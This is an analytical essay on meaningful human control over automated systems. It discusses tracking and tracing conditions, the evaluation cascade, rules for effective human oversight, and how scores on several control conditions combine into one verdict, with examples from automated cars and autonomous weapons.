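Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives two cases that show why a domain is useful. A man tells his car to run over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and the car should probably refuse. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. His plan is terrible, but it seems wrong for a car to refuse a trip because the passenger's reasons for it are bad. Designers could require the car to stay off lawns except in an emergency, and not to assess a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

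A narrow domain also makes a high score easier to get. A shuttle circling a closed university campus at walking pace may respond to nearly every reason that arises there, while a far better car scores lower because it has to cope with a whole city. The shuttle's score is valid as long as the shuttle stays on campus. But a manufacturer could raise its score by shrinking the domain without changing the software, so comparing two scores requires comparing their domains too.

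### Whether tracking shows who is responsible

The gambler's case also shows that "reasons" is ambiguous. His desire to gamble is a motivating reason, one that moves him. The harm to his child is a normative reason, a fact that counts against going whether or not he cares about it. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons. Addicts have plenty of motivating reasons, but theories like Fischer and Ravizza's explain why they may lack control by pointing to good reasons they can't act on.

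Veluwenkamp thinks this creates a problem. Suppose a child runs into the road and an automated car brakes. The reason to brake is that the child would otherwise be hurt, and on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, this is equally a reason for the driver, the manufacturer and everyone else. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, none belongs to the driver in particular, so the car's response to them can't show that she is the one in control. Some defenders of tracking had expected it to help identify who is in control.

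Veluwenkamp's preferred solution still keeps tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves, but lets tracing alone determine who is responsible. A car could then get a full score for tracking, by responding perfectly to every normative reason on the road, even if nobody met the conditions for being responsible for it. We would therefore need a standard for "enough" tracking other than whether it makes somebody responsible, such as how much risk the car may impose on other people.

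Baum and colleagues reply that many of the relevant reasons come from roles. The head of the research group has a reason to keep unpublished manuscripts confidential because she belongs to an institution with that rule, and a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. Even if any rational person ultimately has some reason to respect confidentiality, it shapes her instructions because of her position. So when the agent responds to these reasons, it is responding to her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this argument works only where somebody occupies such a role.

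I find the reply convincing for the agent and less so for the car. A driver has a duty as a driver not to hit children, and a manufacturer has a duty as a manufacturer to build cars that don't hit them. Their roles give each a reason of their own, but both duties call for the same braking, so we couldn't tell from a test of the car's behaviour whose reason it was tracking. Perhaps we don't need to, since both may be responsible. Baum and colleagues likewise expect their account to produce an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. But then responsibility depends mostly on the duties that come with each role, and little on the score.

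### When the reasons don't settle what to do

Even a complete list of relevant reasons may not determine one right action. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually wouldn't.

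Kozlovski thinks that such cases are common and that none of the proposals for improving tracking deals with them. Restricting tracking to normative reasons doesn't help, because these are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A moral domain reduces the number of reasons, but those that remain can still conflict. Kozlovski also rejects the proximity scale, which looks more promising because software could calculate an answer if each reason had a value. In Kozlovski's example, an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. One could invent a number for each consideration and add them up, but Kozlovski finds this absurd, since the numbers would measure nothing.

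This objection is slightly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is not meant to be an absolute value. They only need to rank reasons by nearness, not importance. But the objection applies to a ranking too. Deterrence and reconciliation are about equally distant from whatever the officer does next, so we can't choose between them by preferring the more distant reason.

In these cases the reasons don't require any one option, so no system could get a full score if that meant always doing the one thing the reasons require. It is better to give a full score to a system that always chooses an option the reasons permit, and would choose differently if they stopped permitting it. This fits the moderate standard for people quite well, since a woman who picks law over the clarinet hasn't failed to respond to reasons. It also means that two systems could both have full scores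 and behave differently in the same situation.

But checking each choice separately is again not enough. Software that recommends which of two patients should receive a donated kidney might face a hundred cases in which the reasons permit either choice. If it recommends the richer patient every time, each recommendation is permissible on its own, but the pattern is the same kind of failure as the agent's refusals to students.

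Kozlovski suggests some possibilities but leaves a full solution to future research. The software could detect these cases and pass them to a person, though if they are as common as Kozlovski believes, the person would have to decide a great many of them. Designers could instead choose one precise version of a vague criterion. Or people could commit themselves to one of the options, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, can give them a new reason to choose it. A hospital might commit itself to preferring whoever has waited longest when medical reasons don't decide between two patients. The software would then have a definite reason to track, and the hospital would have to defend its commitment to the patients who lost out. A car that has half a second to choose can't pass the decision to a person, so the people responsible for it would have to make their commitments before it left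 the factory.

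## How much human understanding and ability is enough

Under the tracing condition, people who set a car's behavior before it leaves the factory are properly responsible for that behavior only if they understood what the car would do and knew they might have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) also accept someone who is only in a position to understand the system, which makes the condition easier to meet. They don't specify how well this person has to understand it.

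### Knowledge, skill and an unread manual

Suppose a woman buys a car that steers itself on motorways and never opens the manual, which warns that the car often misses stationary vehicles. She doesn't understand the car, but she could have. If tracing only has to find somebody it is fair to blame, this may be enough, because we blame people for harm they could have avoided with a little effort. But the opportunity to learn has to be real. If the manufacturer changed the braking software overnight and mentioned this on page 40 of a document she had no reason to open, it would be harsh to say she could have known.

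If a driver doesn't understand her car, a family in a broken-down van ahead of her is in the same danger whether she neglected the manual or never had one. So if tracing should also help to prevent crashes, somebody has to actually understand the car, not just have the opportunity to.

Reading the manual might not be enough either. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues require both "know-that", a thorough knowledge of what the system does, and "know-how", the ability to use it fully and correctly. A driver may know that she has to take over when the lane markings disappear but be unable to do so in time.

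They apply this test to three crashes involving partly automated cars. In 2016 a Tesla hit a lorry, and in another crash a Tesla ran into a parked police car. In the third, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 killed a pedestrian. The Volvo detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before it the software determined that the car had to brake. But emergency braking was disabled, and the system had no way to alert the operator that braking was needed. The operator was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact.

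Calvert and colleagues conclude that tracing failed in all three cases, though the drivers and the designers failed in different ways. The drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them, but they probably couldn't judge what they or the car could do in an emergency, because people whose only task is to watch tend to lose attention and react slowly. The designers knew the cars' limits well enough to write warnings about them, but companies used those warnings to protect themselves from blame.

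The evidence about the designers is rather weak. A disclaimer shows what a company wants a court to believe, which may not be what its engineers believe about their own responsibility. A crash also doesn't prove that the driver lacked ability. Calvert and colleagues note that human drivers might not have prevented these accidents even if they had been in control.

### The evaluation cascade

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a way to score tracing instead of declaring that it has succeeded or failed. They call it an evaluation cascade and credit it to Calvert and colleagues, whose analysis of the three crashes uses words rather than scores. The assessors, typically policy makers or engineers, consider four aspects:

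- *A. Operational control*: whether anyone or anything is operating the vehicle.
- *B. Human involvement*: whether a person is involved.
- *C. Understanding and use*: whether that person can understand the system and use it.
- *D. Moral responsibility*: whether that person can understand their own moral responsibility for the system.

Everyone who might be in control, such as the driver or a designer, gets a score for each aspect on a six-point scale. The published results are out of 5, so the scale presumably runs from 0 to 5. The assessors then combine the scores in this order:

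1. For A, they take the highest score that anybody received. This is the critical score for A.
2. For B, they again take the highest score, compare it with the critical score for A, and keep the lower of the two.
3. For C, they do the same, using the critical score for B.
4. For D, they do the same, using the critical score for C. The result is the final score for tracing.

They take the highest score because, if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, it may not matter that others do worse. They keep the lower score at each step because the later aspects depend on the earlier ones. For example, an excellent understanding of the car doesn't help if the person who has it isn't involved.

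The published example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or the software can drive:

| Aspect | Critical score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 |
| C. Understanding and use | 2 |
| D. Moral responsibility | 2 |

The final score is therefore 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish that something was operating the car and who was involved, but nobody scored more than 2 for understanding the car and being able to use it. An inattentive driver would probably fail at the same step. She may know that others will blame her for a crash, but she can't use the car as its designers intended if she isn't watching the road.

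It is harder to tell what went wrong at D. The critical score for D can't be higher than the one for C, which is 2, so the best score anyone received for grasping their moral responsibility could have been anything from 2 to 5. If the manufacturer responded by training its engineers in ethics, the final score would stay at 2.

The cascade has no threshold for how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover exactly how much control makes someone a suitable person to hold responsible, because that depends on further philosophical, cultural and social considerations. The experts who discussed the firefighting robot didn't want a cut-off for tracing.

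### When each person has half of what is needed

The cascade takes the highest score for each aspect before it compares the aspects, so the highest scores can come from different people. This turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose we put invented numbers on what Calvert and colleagues found in the three crashes, and assume that A and B both score 5:

| | C. Understanding and use | D. Moral responsibility | Lower of the two |
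|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Designer | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | |

The cascade uses the designer's score for C and the driver's score for D, so the car gets 5 out of 5, even though Calvert and colleagues found a gap in control in this arrangement. The cascade would also give the top score to the 2018 paper's example of a failure of tracing, a weapon that only its programmers understood and only its commanders felt responsible for.

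The assessors could avoid this by working in the opposite order. For each person they would take the lower of the scores for C and D, and then they would take the highest of these results. If s(p, k) is the score of person p on aspect k, the two rules for C and D are:

cascade = the minimum over k of the maximum over p of s(p, k)

single-person rule = the maximum over p of the minimum over k of s(p, k)

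The single-person rule gives 2 in this example. It never gives a higher score than the cascade, and they give the same score whenever one person has the highest score for both aspects. In the published example, the single-person rule would also give 2 at most, because nobody scored above 2 for understanding. The rule shouldn't cover A, because a designer can understand a car and accept responsibility for it without operating it.

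One might object that the single-person rule is too strict for complicated machines, since perhaps nobody at a car company fully understands the cameras, the brakes and the psychology of drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues seem sympathetic to shared control, since they say several people may be in control by meeting different criteria to different extents. But they still require at least one person, "ideally more", who can appreciate both the system's capabilities and their own role.

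The weapon example suggests a compromise. The problem was that both programmers and commanders made wrong assumptions and nobody was in charge of correcting them, not that the knowledge was divided between the two groups. A person with that job would need to know when the weapon is likely to fail, but wouldn't need to understand every line of code. She would also have to make sure that the people using the weapon know when it is likely to fail, and accept responsibility if they didn't.

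Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that no one was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood the driver-assistance functions in the cars they bought. Some of the examiners doubted that training could solve the problem, and the group urged designers not to make monitoring the automation a key part of driving.

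### Whether assessors would agree

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the scores as subjective, and they don't report any test of whether two assessors would give the same car the same score. Assessors would probably agree about operational control, which they can observe, but they might well disagree about understanding. An engineer who helped write the manual may give the typical driver a 4, while a driving examiner who often sees owners surprised by their own cars may give a 1.

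Disagreement between assessors matters more because the cascade takes the lowest score as the final score instead of averaging them. In the published example, the lowest scores were for understanding and moral responsibility, which are also the hardest aspects to judge. The final score will therefore often depend on the aspects that assessors disagree about most.

Taking the highest score for each aspect also means that a car is likely to score higher the more people the assessor considers. Suppose ten people work on a car, all deserve a 2 for understanding, and the assessor judges each a little too high or too low. At least one will probably get a 3, and the cascade uses that 3.

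Another option is to ask the drivers. After each trial in their simulator, George and colleagues asked drivers seven questions about control and responsibility. A driver is the best source on how responsible she feels. But if she doesn't know that her car misses motorcycles in low sun, she may wrongly report that she has plenty of control. Tracing requires her to be right about what the car can do, so somebody else has to check. The obvious first step would be to have several assessors score the same cars separately and publish how much their scores differed.

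### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare a person's ability with what others ask of her, which requires no overall score. They adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines share control:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes a person's skill and the tools and time she has. Authority is the control that the system and the organisation allow her to exercise. Both people and machines can have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility.

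These three things have no common unit, so it isn't obvious how one could be greater than another. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also put the rule in terms of tasks, which makes it easier to apply. People should be responsible only for tasks that they have the authority to perform, and they should have authority only over tasks that they are able to perform. (At one point their paper says that authority should not be smaller than ability, which reverses the rule. It would mean giving authority to anyone capable of using it, including a passenger who can reach the steering wheel.)

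Their hiring case shows how authority can exceed ability. A manager has the final say over whom to hire, but she signs off on the software's recommendations without assessing the applicants herself. Similarly, a driver may have the authority to take over at any time but lack the ability, because the car warns her of danger only at the last second.

A system can also fail the test without any change to the machine. Suppose a company sells a car that drives itself in traffic jams, tells customers they may read a book while it does so, and accepts responsibility for any collision. The company then changes its terms to make the driver responsible. The software is the same, and the driver is no better at noticing a braking failure while reading. But she is now responsible for a task she can't perform, so the arrangement fails the test.

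The cascade wouldn't detect this change. It might even give the car a higher score on Tuesday, because the new terms made the driver more aware that others may hold her responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues mention Madeleine Elish's term for the driver's position, the "moral crumple zone". People in this zone get the blame for something they couldn't control.

The rule that people's responsibility shouldn't exceed their ability only makes sense if "responsibility" means what a contract, an employer or the law assigns to somebody. If it meant moral responsibility, and people can't be morally responsible for what they can't control, then nobody's responsibility could exceed their ability and the rule would be impossible to break. The rule is useful because companies and governments can assign responsibility to whomever they like. As Calvert and colleagues point out, saying somebody should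 be in control doesn't mean they are, or can be.

But the rule alone doesn't prevent responsibility gaps. If the company's terms made nobody responsible for collisions, nobody would have more responsibility than authority, and the rule would be satisfied. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add that the abilities and authority of the whole system, including the machine's, must trace back to the responsibilities of particular people, such as designers, operators and managers. All of the responsibility must then fall on people, none of whom may have more than they can handle.

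The rule also leaves open how well a person must perform a task to count as able to do it. A driver who takes over safely nine times out of ten is able to do it in one sense, but few passengers would accept that rate. Somebody still has to decide how reliable and how fast she must be. This is easier than deciding how much she must understand about the car in general, because it concerns one task and people can test the answer.

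### Who decided what

After an accident, having a responsible and capable person is little use if nobody can work out who it is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore require explicit links, in both directions, between human decisions and the system's actions. For the forward link, anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must be aware of their responsibility at the time, even if the machine will carry the decision out. For the backward link, people must be able to readily identify the decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. In practice, this means keeping a log of decisions about design, use and policy.

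Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement may be more demanding than the 2018 condition, and it clearly is. The 2018 condition requires one person with the right kind of awareness, whereas the forward link applies to everyone who makes a morally significant decision. The 2018 condition also doesn't require records. In their view, tracing can fail even when everyone acted responsibly, if nobody can follow the machine's action back to the people who caused it.

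The Uber crash shows why both links matter. Somebody had disabled emergency braking, and with a good log, investigators could trace the pedestrian's death to that decision and the person who made it. But they couldn't learn from the log whether that person realised at the time that an operator who received no alerts would now be the pedestrian's only protection. If an engineer quickly approved the change as one of forty settings, the forward link could be missing even though the backward link was perfect.

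It is less clear how many decisions the forward link should cover, but the requirement is more plausible if it covers only those whose effects people could reasonably have foreseen. The hiring software learned what a good applicant looks like from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews, so a manager who wrote a harsh review three years ago has slightly influenced which applicants the software rejects. She couldn't have known this when she wrote it, but it would be absurd to conclude that the company has therefore lost control of its hiring. The narrower requirement would apply to whoever chose to train the software on the reviews and whoever set the pass mark, but not to the manager.

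"Readily" is also vague. An investigator might find the relevant decision in ten minutes, or only after six months of reading old emails. A victim's family would hardly say the investigator had found it readily in the second case.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that the person who supervises a system needs four things to achieve it:

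- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give her any.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what she could do about it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the options open to her and then carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, each of the four conditions is necessary for a person's oversight to be effective, and the four together are sufficient. This is a stronger claim than the 2018 account makes for tracking and tracing. Sterz and colleagues also hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

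Tracing doesn't require good intentions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy it, but he wouldn't be an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who supervises a university's admissions software and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but he isn't an effective overseer either, because he uses them to make the outcome worse.

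On the other hand, Sterz and colleagues don't require the overseer to realise that others may hold her responsible. They list a feeling of accountability among 16 factors that affect oversight, and they think it can help or hinder. It may make her pay more attention. But if she has to file a report every time she overrules the software, she may let some bad decisions through because she doubts that she could justify stopping them. So making people more aware of their responsibility could sometimes make oversight worse, even though it always counts in a system's favour in the cascade.

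The self-control condition helps with the inattentive driver. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person couldn't keep their mind from wandering. She lacks self-control in their sense, so she isn't effective, nor is she morally responsible for what she misses. A colleague who could easily have kept watching but preferred to play a game on his phone has self-control but lacks the intention to do his job, and he is responsible. An observer would see only that both failed to look at the screen. To decide which of them the Uber operator resembled, we would have to know how long a normal person could have kept paying attention in that seat.

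This account also supports the single-person rule. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, for example an overseer and the organisation that uses the system, but each must have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who knows about a danger but can't stop it isn't responsible for it, even if a colleague who is unaware of the danger has a stop button. They note that the definition could be adapted to cover responsibility held by a group, but they don't adapt it themselves.

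None of the four conditions has a stated minimum. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees, and that calling an overseer "effective" means she is effective enough for her context. They leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different jobs require different things. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button. For software that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that a person can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the company that supplied it. They consider how much is enough in a given context an important question, but one beyond the scope of their paper.

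The claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient is not very informative unless it specifies how much understanding and ability is enough. If an overseer seemed to meet all four and still missed a serious danger, one could always say that her knowledge wasn't sufficient. To test the claim, somebody would have to say in advance what she needs to know and how quickly she needs to act. For the factory robot, they might require her to notice when its arm comes within a metre of a colleague and to stop it within half a second.

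Even then, meeting the standard once wouldn't be enough. Sterz and colleagues point out that people are especially likely to stop checking a machine when it works well, and that it can be rational for them to focus on other tasks. If the robot makes a mistake every day, the woman beside it will probably keep watching its arm. If an update reduces this to one mistake a year, she may no longer be looking when it happens, even though she has the same training and the same stop button.

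## How scores on several conditions combine into one verdict

The woman beside the factory robot has good training and a working stop button, but she has stopped watching. Suppose an assessor gives her 0.9 out of 1 for understanding the robot, 0.9 for her power to stop it and 0.2 for attention. To decide whether she has enough control, the assessor needs an aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one score or verdict. Three simple rules give very different answers:

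- *The average* adds the scores and divides by three: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67.
- *The geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes the cube root: the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 is about 0.55.
- *The lowest-score rule* ignores everything except the worst score, which is 0.2.

If the factory requires 0.6, she passes under the average rule and fails under the other two. If it requires 0.5, she fails only under the lowest-score rule. So two people can hold the threshold view, agree on the pass mark and all three scores, and still reach opposite verdicts because they combine the scores differently.

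People who hold the degree view have the same problem. Suppose a second worker scores 0.6 on every condition, and therefore 0.6 under every rule. The average ranks the first worker's control above hers, and the other two rules rank it below. An engineer who only wants to know which of them has more control still has to choose a rule. If one worker scored higher than the other on every condition, all three rules would rank her first, so the choice matters only when the scores are mixed.

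### How much a strong score can make up for

Compensation means letting a high score on one condition make up for a low score on another. Changing one score at a time shows how much of it each rule allows:

| Understanding, stopping power, attention | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 (more training) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
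| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 (slightly more attention) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 (no attention at all) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

With the average, a tenth of a point counts the same whichever condition it comes from, so a worker who never looks at the robot still scores 0.60. With the geometric mean, proportions matter. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, so when attention is the lower score, a little more attention helps much more than a little more training. With the lowest-score rule, only the worst condition counts, and high scores on the others can't compensate for it. A factory that trained its workers superbly would therefore do no better than one whose workers scored 0.2 for everything.

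The right rule depends on how the conditions work together. To prevent an accident, the woman has to notice the danger, know what to do and have a working button. If the scores were the chances that each of these steps succeeds, and the steps were independent, she would prevent only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%, of accidents, which is worse than her lowest score. But if the factory added a second person who could also stop the robot, each could make up for the other's lapses. If each independently caught 80% of dangers, together they would catch 96%.

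All three rules also assume that 0.2 for attention is as bad as 0.2 for understanding. Her attention might score 0.2 if an assessor measures the share of the shift she spends watching the arm, but 0.7 if the assessor measures the share of dangerous moments she notices. With the second measure, the lowest-score rule would give 0.7 instead of 0.2, although nothing about her has changed. Separate pass marks avoid comparing the two scores, because the assessor only has to decide whether her attention and her understanding are each sufficient.

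Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, gives a formula that scores how well an organisation's decision system would keep working after its designers had left. The formula takes the geometric mean of six factors, including human oversight, and then makes a deduction for unresolved risk. Sarker chose a geometric mean to limit how far high scores on some factors can make up for a low score on another. In an invented example, oversight gets 0.85, the other factors get between 0.70 and 0.95, and the final score is 0.738. If oversight fell to zero, the final score would also be zero, whereas an ordinary average with the same deduction would stay above 0.6.

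Sarker calls this property non-compensation, but it holds only when a factor scores exactly zero. With oversight at 0.1, the other five factors would still raise the final score to 0.52, and with oversight at 0.01, to 0.35. An assessor's choice between 0.01 and 0 would therefore greatly change the final score, even though the two numbers describe almost the same organisation. Sarker presents the framework as conceptual and has not tested it in the field.

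### A scored model for cyber weapons

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak and colleagues use a weighted average. They score cyber operations by states on five dimensions, each from 0 to 1:

- *Understanding* (weight 0.25): whether the state studied how the system behaves before using it.
- *Prediction* (0.25): whether the state can list the targets in advance.
- *Override* (0.30): whether a designated person can abort the operation at any time.
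- *Time* (0.10): how long people have between seeing an action and being unable to reverse it.
- *Audit* (0.10): whether the system keeps a log that somebody outside the unit can review.

Override has the largest weight, 0.30, because the EU's AI Act and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat the ability to stop a system as a main difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. Neither specifies a weight, and Nayak and colleagues describe 0.30 as a design choice.

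They derive the pass mark from an imaginary system that only just satisfies two rules of the law of war. The first is proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. They represent it with R, the smallest acceptable ratio of advantage to harm, and give the system an override score of 1 − 1/R. With R at 15, this is 14/15, or about 0.933. The second is distinction, the rule about telling civilian targets from military ones. They use p, the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian, and give the system a score of p on each of the other four dimensions.

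The threshold is the imaginary system's total. The four other dimensions have a combined weight of 0.70, so:

threshold = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.70 × p + 0.28

If p is 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For wholly civilian targets, p is 1 and the threshold is 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98. The state has to score higher for understanding, prediction, time and audit when the targets are more likely to be civilian.

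That is a sensible direction, but the formula lowers the threshold too far for purely military targets. For these p is 0, so the threshold drops to 0.28 and the imaginary system scores nothing for understanding or prediction. A commander using this system would know as little as someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

The link between the law and the scores is also an assumption. The principle of proportionality does not imply that a ratio of 15 to 1 corresponds to an override score of 0.933. Nayak and colleagues call their weights and scores illustrative, and no court has adopted their value for R.

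### Passing the total without meeting the conditions

A system can reach the threshold without resembling the imaginary system. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a system with full marks on four dimensions and 0.60 on override totals 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. This passes at 0.875, although 0.60 is far below 0.933. On their scale, 0.5 describes a system that people can abort only through a channel that may not be available during the operation, and 0.60 is only slightly better.

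A system can have even worse gaps in time or audit and still get a high total, because those two conditions have such small weights. With full marks on every other condition, it gets 0.90 if it either keeps no log of its actions or takes actions that become irreversible as soon as anyone can see them.

Giving override more weight would block the first example but not the others. Nayak and colleagues try override weights of up to 0.45, shrinking the other weights in proportion. At 0.45, the system with the weak override would score 0.82 and fail, since the threshold would be about 0.89. But the system without a log would score 0.92 and pass by a wider margin than before, because audit would count for less.

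They therefore require assessors to compare a system's score with the imaginary system's on each dimension, as well as in total. A system that passes all five checks must also pass the total, so the total can never change a favourable verdict. It can only save time, because a system whose total is too low must have failed at least one check.

In the same paper, however, they claim that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". They argue that the total never rises when one score falls and the others stay the same. This is true, but a trade involves one score falling while another rises. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on all five dimensions, and its makers cut override to 0.7 while raising the other four scores to 1. The total rises from 0.90 to 0.91, so only the separate checks would reveal the loss of override.

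The difference affects the only system that passes in the paper, an invented program for network defence with a kill switch and a public legal review. Its total is 0.91, and Nayak and colleagues conclude that it clears the threshold as long as p is at most 0.90. But it scores only 0.85 for prediction, so it fails that check if p is any higher than 0.85. For targets between 0.85 and 0.90, the system therefore passes on its total but fails the check on prediction.

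The eleven real operations in the paper don't raise this difficulty, because with p at 0.85 they all fall short on every dimension and fail whichever rule the assessor uses. The highest total is 0.66, for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years. The choice of rule can still change how the operations rank. WannaCry, the ransomware that hit British hospitals, has a slightly higher total than Industroyer2 (0.20 versus 0.19), but its lowest single score is lower (0.10 versus 0.15).

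Nayak and colleagues also had three instances of a large language model score all twelve cases without seeing the original scores. The real operations did even worse than before, and the invented program failed with scores between 0.80 and 0.82. The three instances gave very similar scores, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among different experts would be. The result still suggests that a pass by 0.035 depends heavily on who is scoring.

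### When one condition helps to meet another

A sum like this treats the conditions as separate. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that in military practice they depend on one another. He compared what governments, campaigners and scholars wrote about control over autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2021, and found five main elements:

1. *Awareness*: the person who decides to use the weapon understands it, the place where it will operate and how the two will interact.
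2. *Weaponeering*: that person chooses a suitable weapon, and can decide against an autonomous one.
3. *Context control*: they limit the weapon's targets, area or time, or keep a link through which somebody can intervene.
4. *Predictability*: they can foresee what the weapon will do.
5. *Accountability*: somebody can fairly answer for the result.

Kwik arranges these elements in the order in which a commander would deal with them, without scoring them, and describes how the earlier ones lead to the later ones. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on it. Awareness and context control then produce predictability, which he regards as a goal of the other elements. Accountability comes last, and he expects it to follow if the commander has done everything else properly.

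Context control can make a weapon predictable, as in Wood's example of a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. If the commander confines it for an hour to a piece of desert where the only vehicles are tanks, she can predict its targets well, even though its software hasn't changed.

The restriction lets her foresee what the weapon will do, which is what the condition required, so it would be misleading to call this compensation. An assessor who averaged scores for all five elements would also count her decision twice, once under context control and again under predictability.

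Kwik uses the word "compensated" for awareness. He thinks a commander who has great difficulty understanding an advanced system can make up for it by restricting the system much more tightly. This works partly by reducing how much she has to understand. If the weapon is restricted to an empty desert, she needs to know how it behaves there, not how it would behave in a city.

But she also has to understand the weapon well enough to choose the right restrictions. If nobody has told her about the bulldozers, she has no reason to keep the weapon away from a building site. The order of Kwik's stages implies this, because the commander has to complete the awareness stage before she sets limits. He also cites an earlier paper in which he and Tom van Engers argued that nobody can lawfully use a system too opaque for them to understand sufficiently. So tighter restrictions can reduce how much a commander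 needs to understand, but probably not to zero.

Other scholars whom Kwik quotes go further, writing that an inability to understand a weapon's possible effects "may be fully compensated by a full capacity to decide on its use". This is true of a commander who decides not to use the weapon, but if she does use it, her freedom to refuse hasn't helped her foresee what it will hit.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommend combining limits on how people use the weapon, control of the environment, and human supervision. They write that these measures can "reduce or at least compensate for" the weapon's unpredictability. A ten-minute time limit reduces it, because less can happen in ten minutes than in a day. Keeping civilians out of the area compensates for it, because the weapon's mistakes are then less likely to kill a civilian, even though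 the commander may be just as unsure about what it will strike.

To tell the two apart, an assessor can ask what a condition is for and whether people have achieved that purpose in some other way. If they have, the condition deserves a high score. If they haven't, whoever accepts the system has to argue that its other strengths outweigh what is missing.

Defensive software is a good test case. It often has no override, because its value lies in reacting faster than people can. Nayak and colleagues consider giving such software its own threshold, with less weight on override and more on audit and prediction. Better prediction could partly make up for the missing override, since people would have fewer surprises to stop. But a better log could not prevent harm as an override can, because it might show who was to blame for shutting down a hospital's network only after the network had gone down.

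### Which conditions nothing else can replace

If high scores on other conditions can't make up for a low score on one, that condition needs its own minimum, which must be met however high the total is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imply this when they call tracking and tracing necessary.

An assessor can accept this without adopting the lowest-score rule, which the evaluation cascade applies across its four aspects. The assessor could instead require a minimum for each irreplaceable condition and allow compensation above it. The factory might require that its workers notice at least 70% of dangerous moments, but let better training make up for a slightly slower button. An arrangement would be acceptable if it met every minimum, and a weighted score could rank the acceptable arrangements.

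Understanding is the strongest candidate for one of these minimums. Roff and Moyes disagree with Wood about much else, but all three require it. If a person presses a button whenever prompted, without understanding what it will do, a more reliable button doesn't make up for that. How much the person has to know is still disputed.

There is less agreement about the ability to intervene. It was the only element that some of Kwik's sources actively opposed as a strict legal requirement, while others insisted that people must take part in decisions in real time. Kwik kept it in his framework but noted the disagreement. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control at the point of use, and militaries may need to run autonomous systems at human speed to preserve that control. Wood, however, accepts limits set before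 launch.

These positions are closer than they look. A commander who chooses the area and the time limit just before launch arguably exercises control at the point of use, unlike a programmer who wrote the software two years earlier. The positions still differ on whether somebody must also be able to stop the weapon after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini let the required level of involvement vary with the situation rather than give a single answer.

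The ability to stop a weapon matters mainly because something may happen that nobody foresaw at launch. If Wood's weapon searches a closed desert for an hour, little could happen, and good limits can almost entirely replace an override. If it searches beside a main road for a day, refugees might arrive in trucks in the tenth hour, and the commander can't protect them with limits she chose for an empty road. An override therefore looks like a minimum requirement beside the road, however well the commander scores on everything else.

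## What each view asks of designers and assessors

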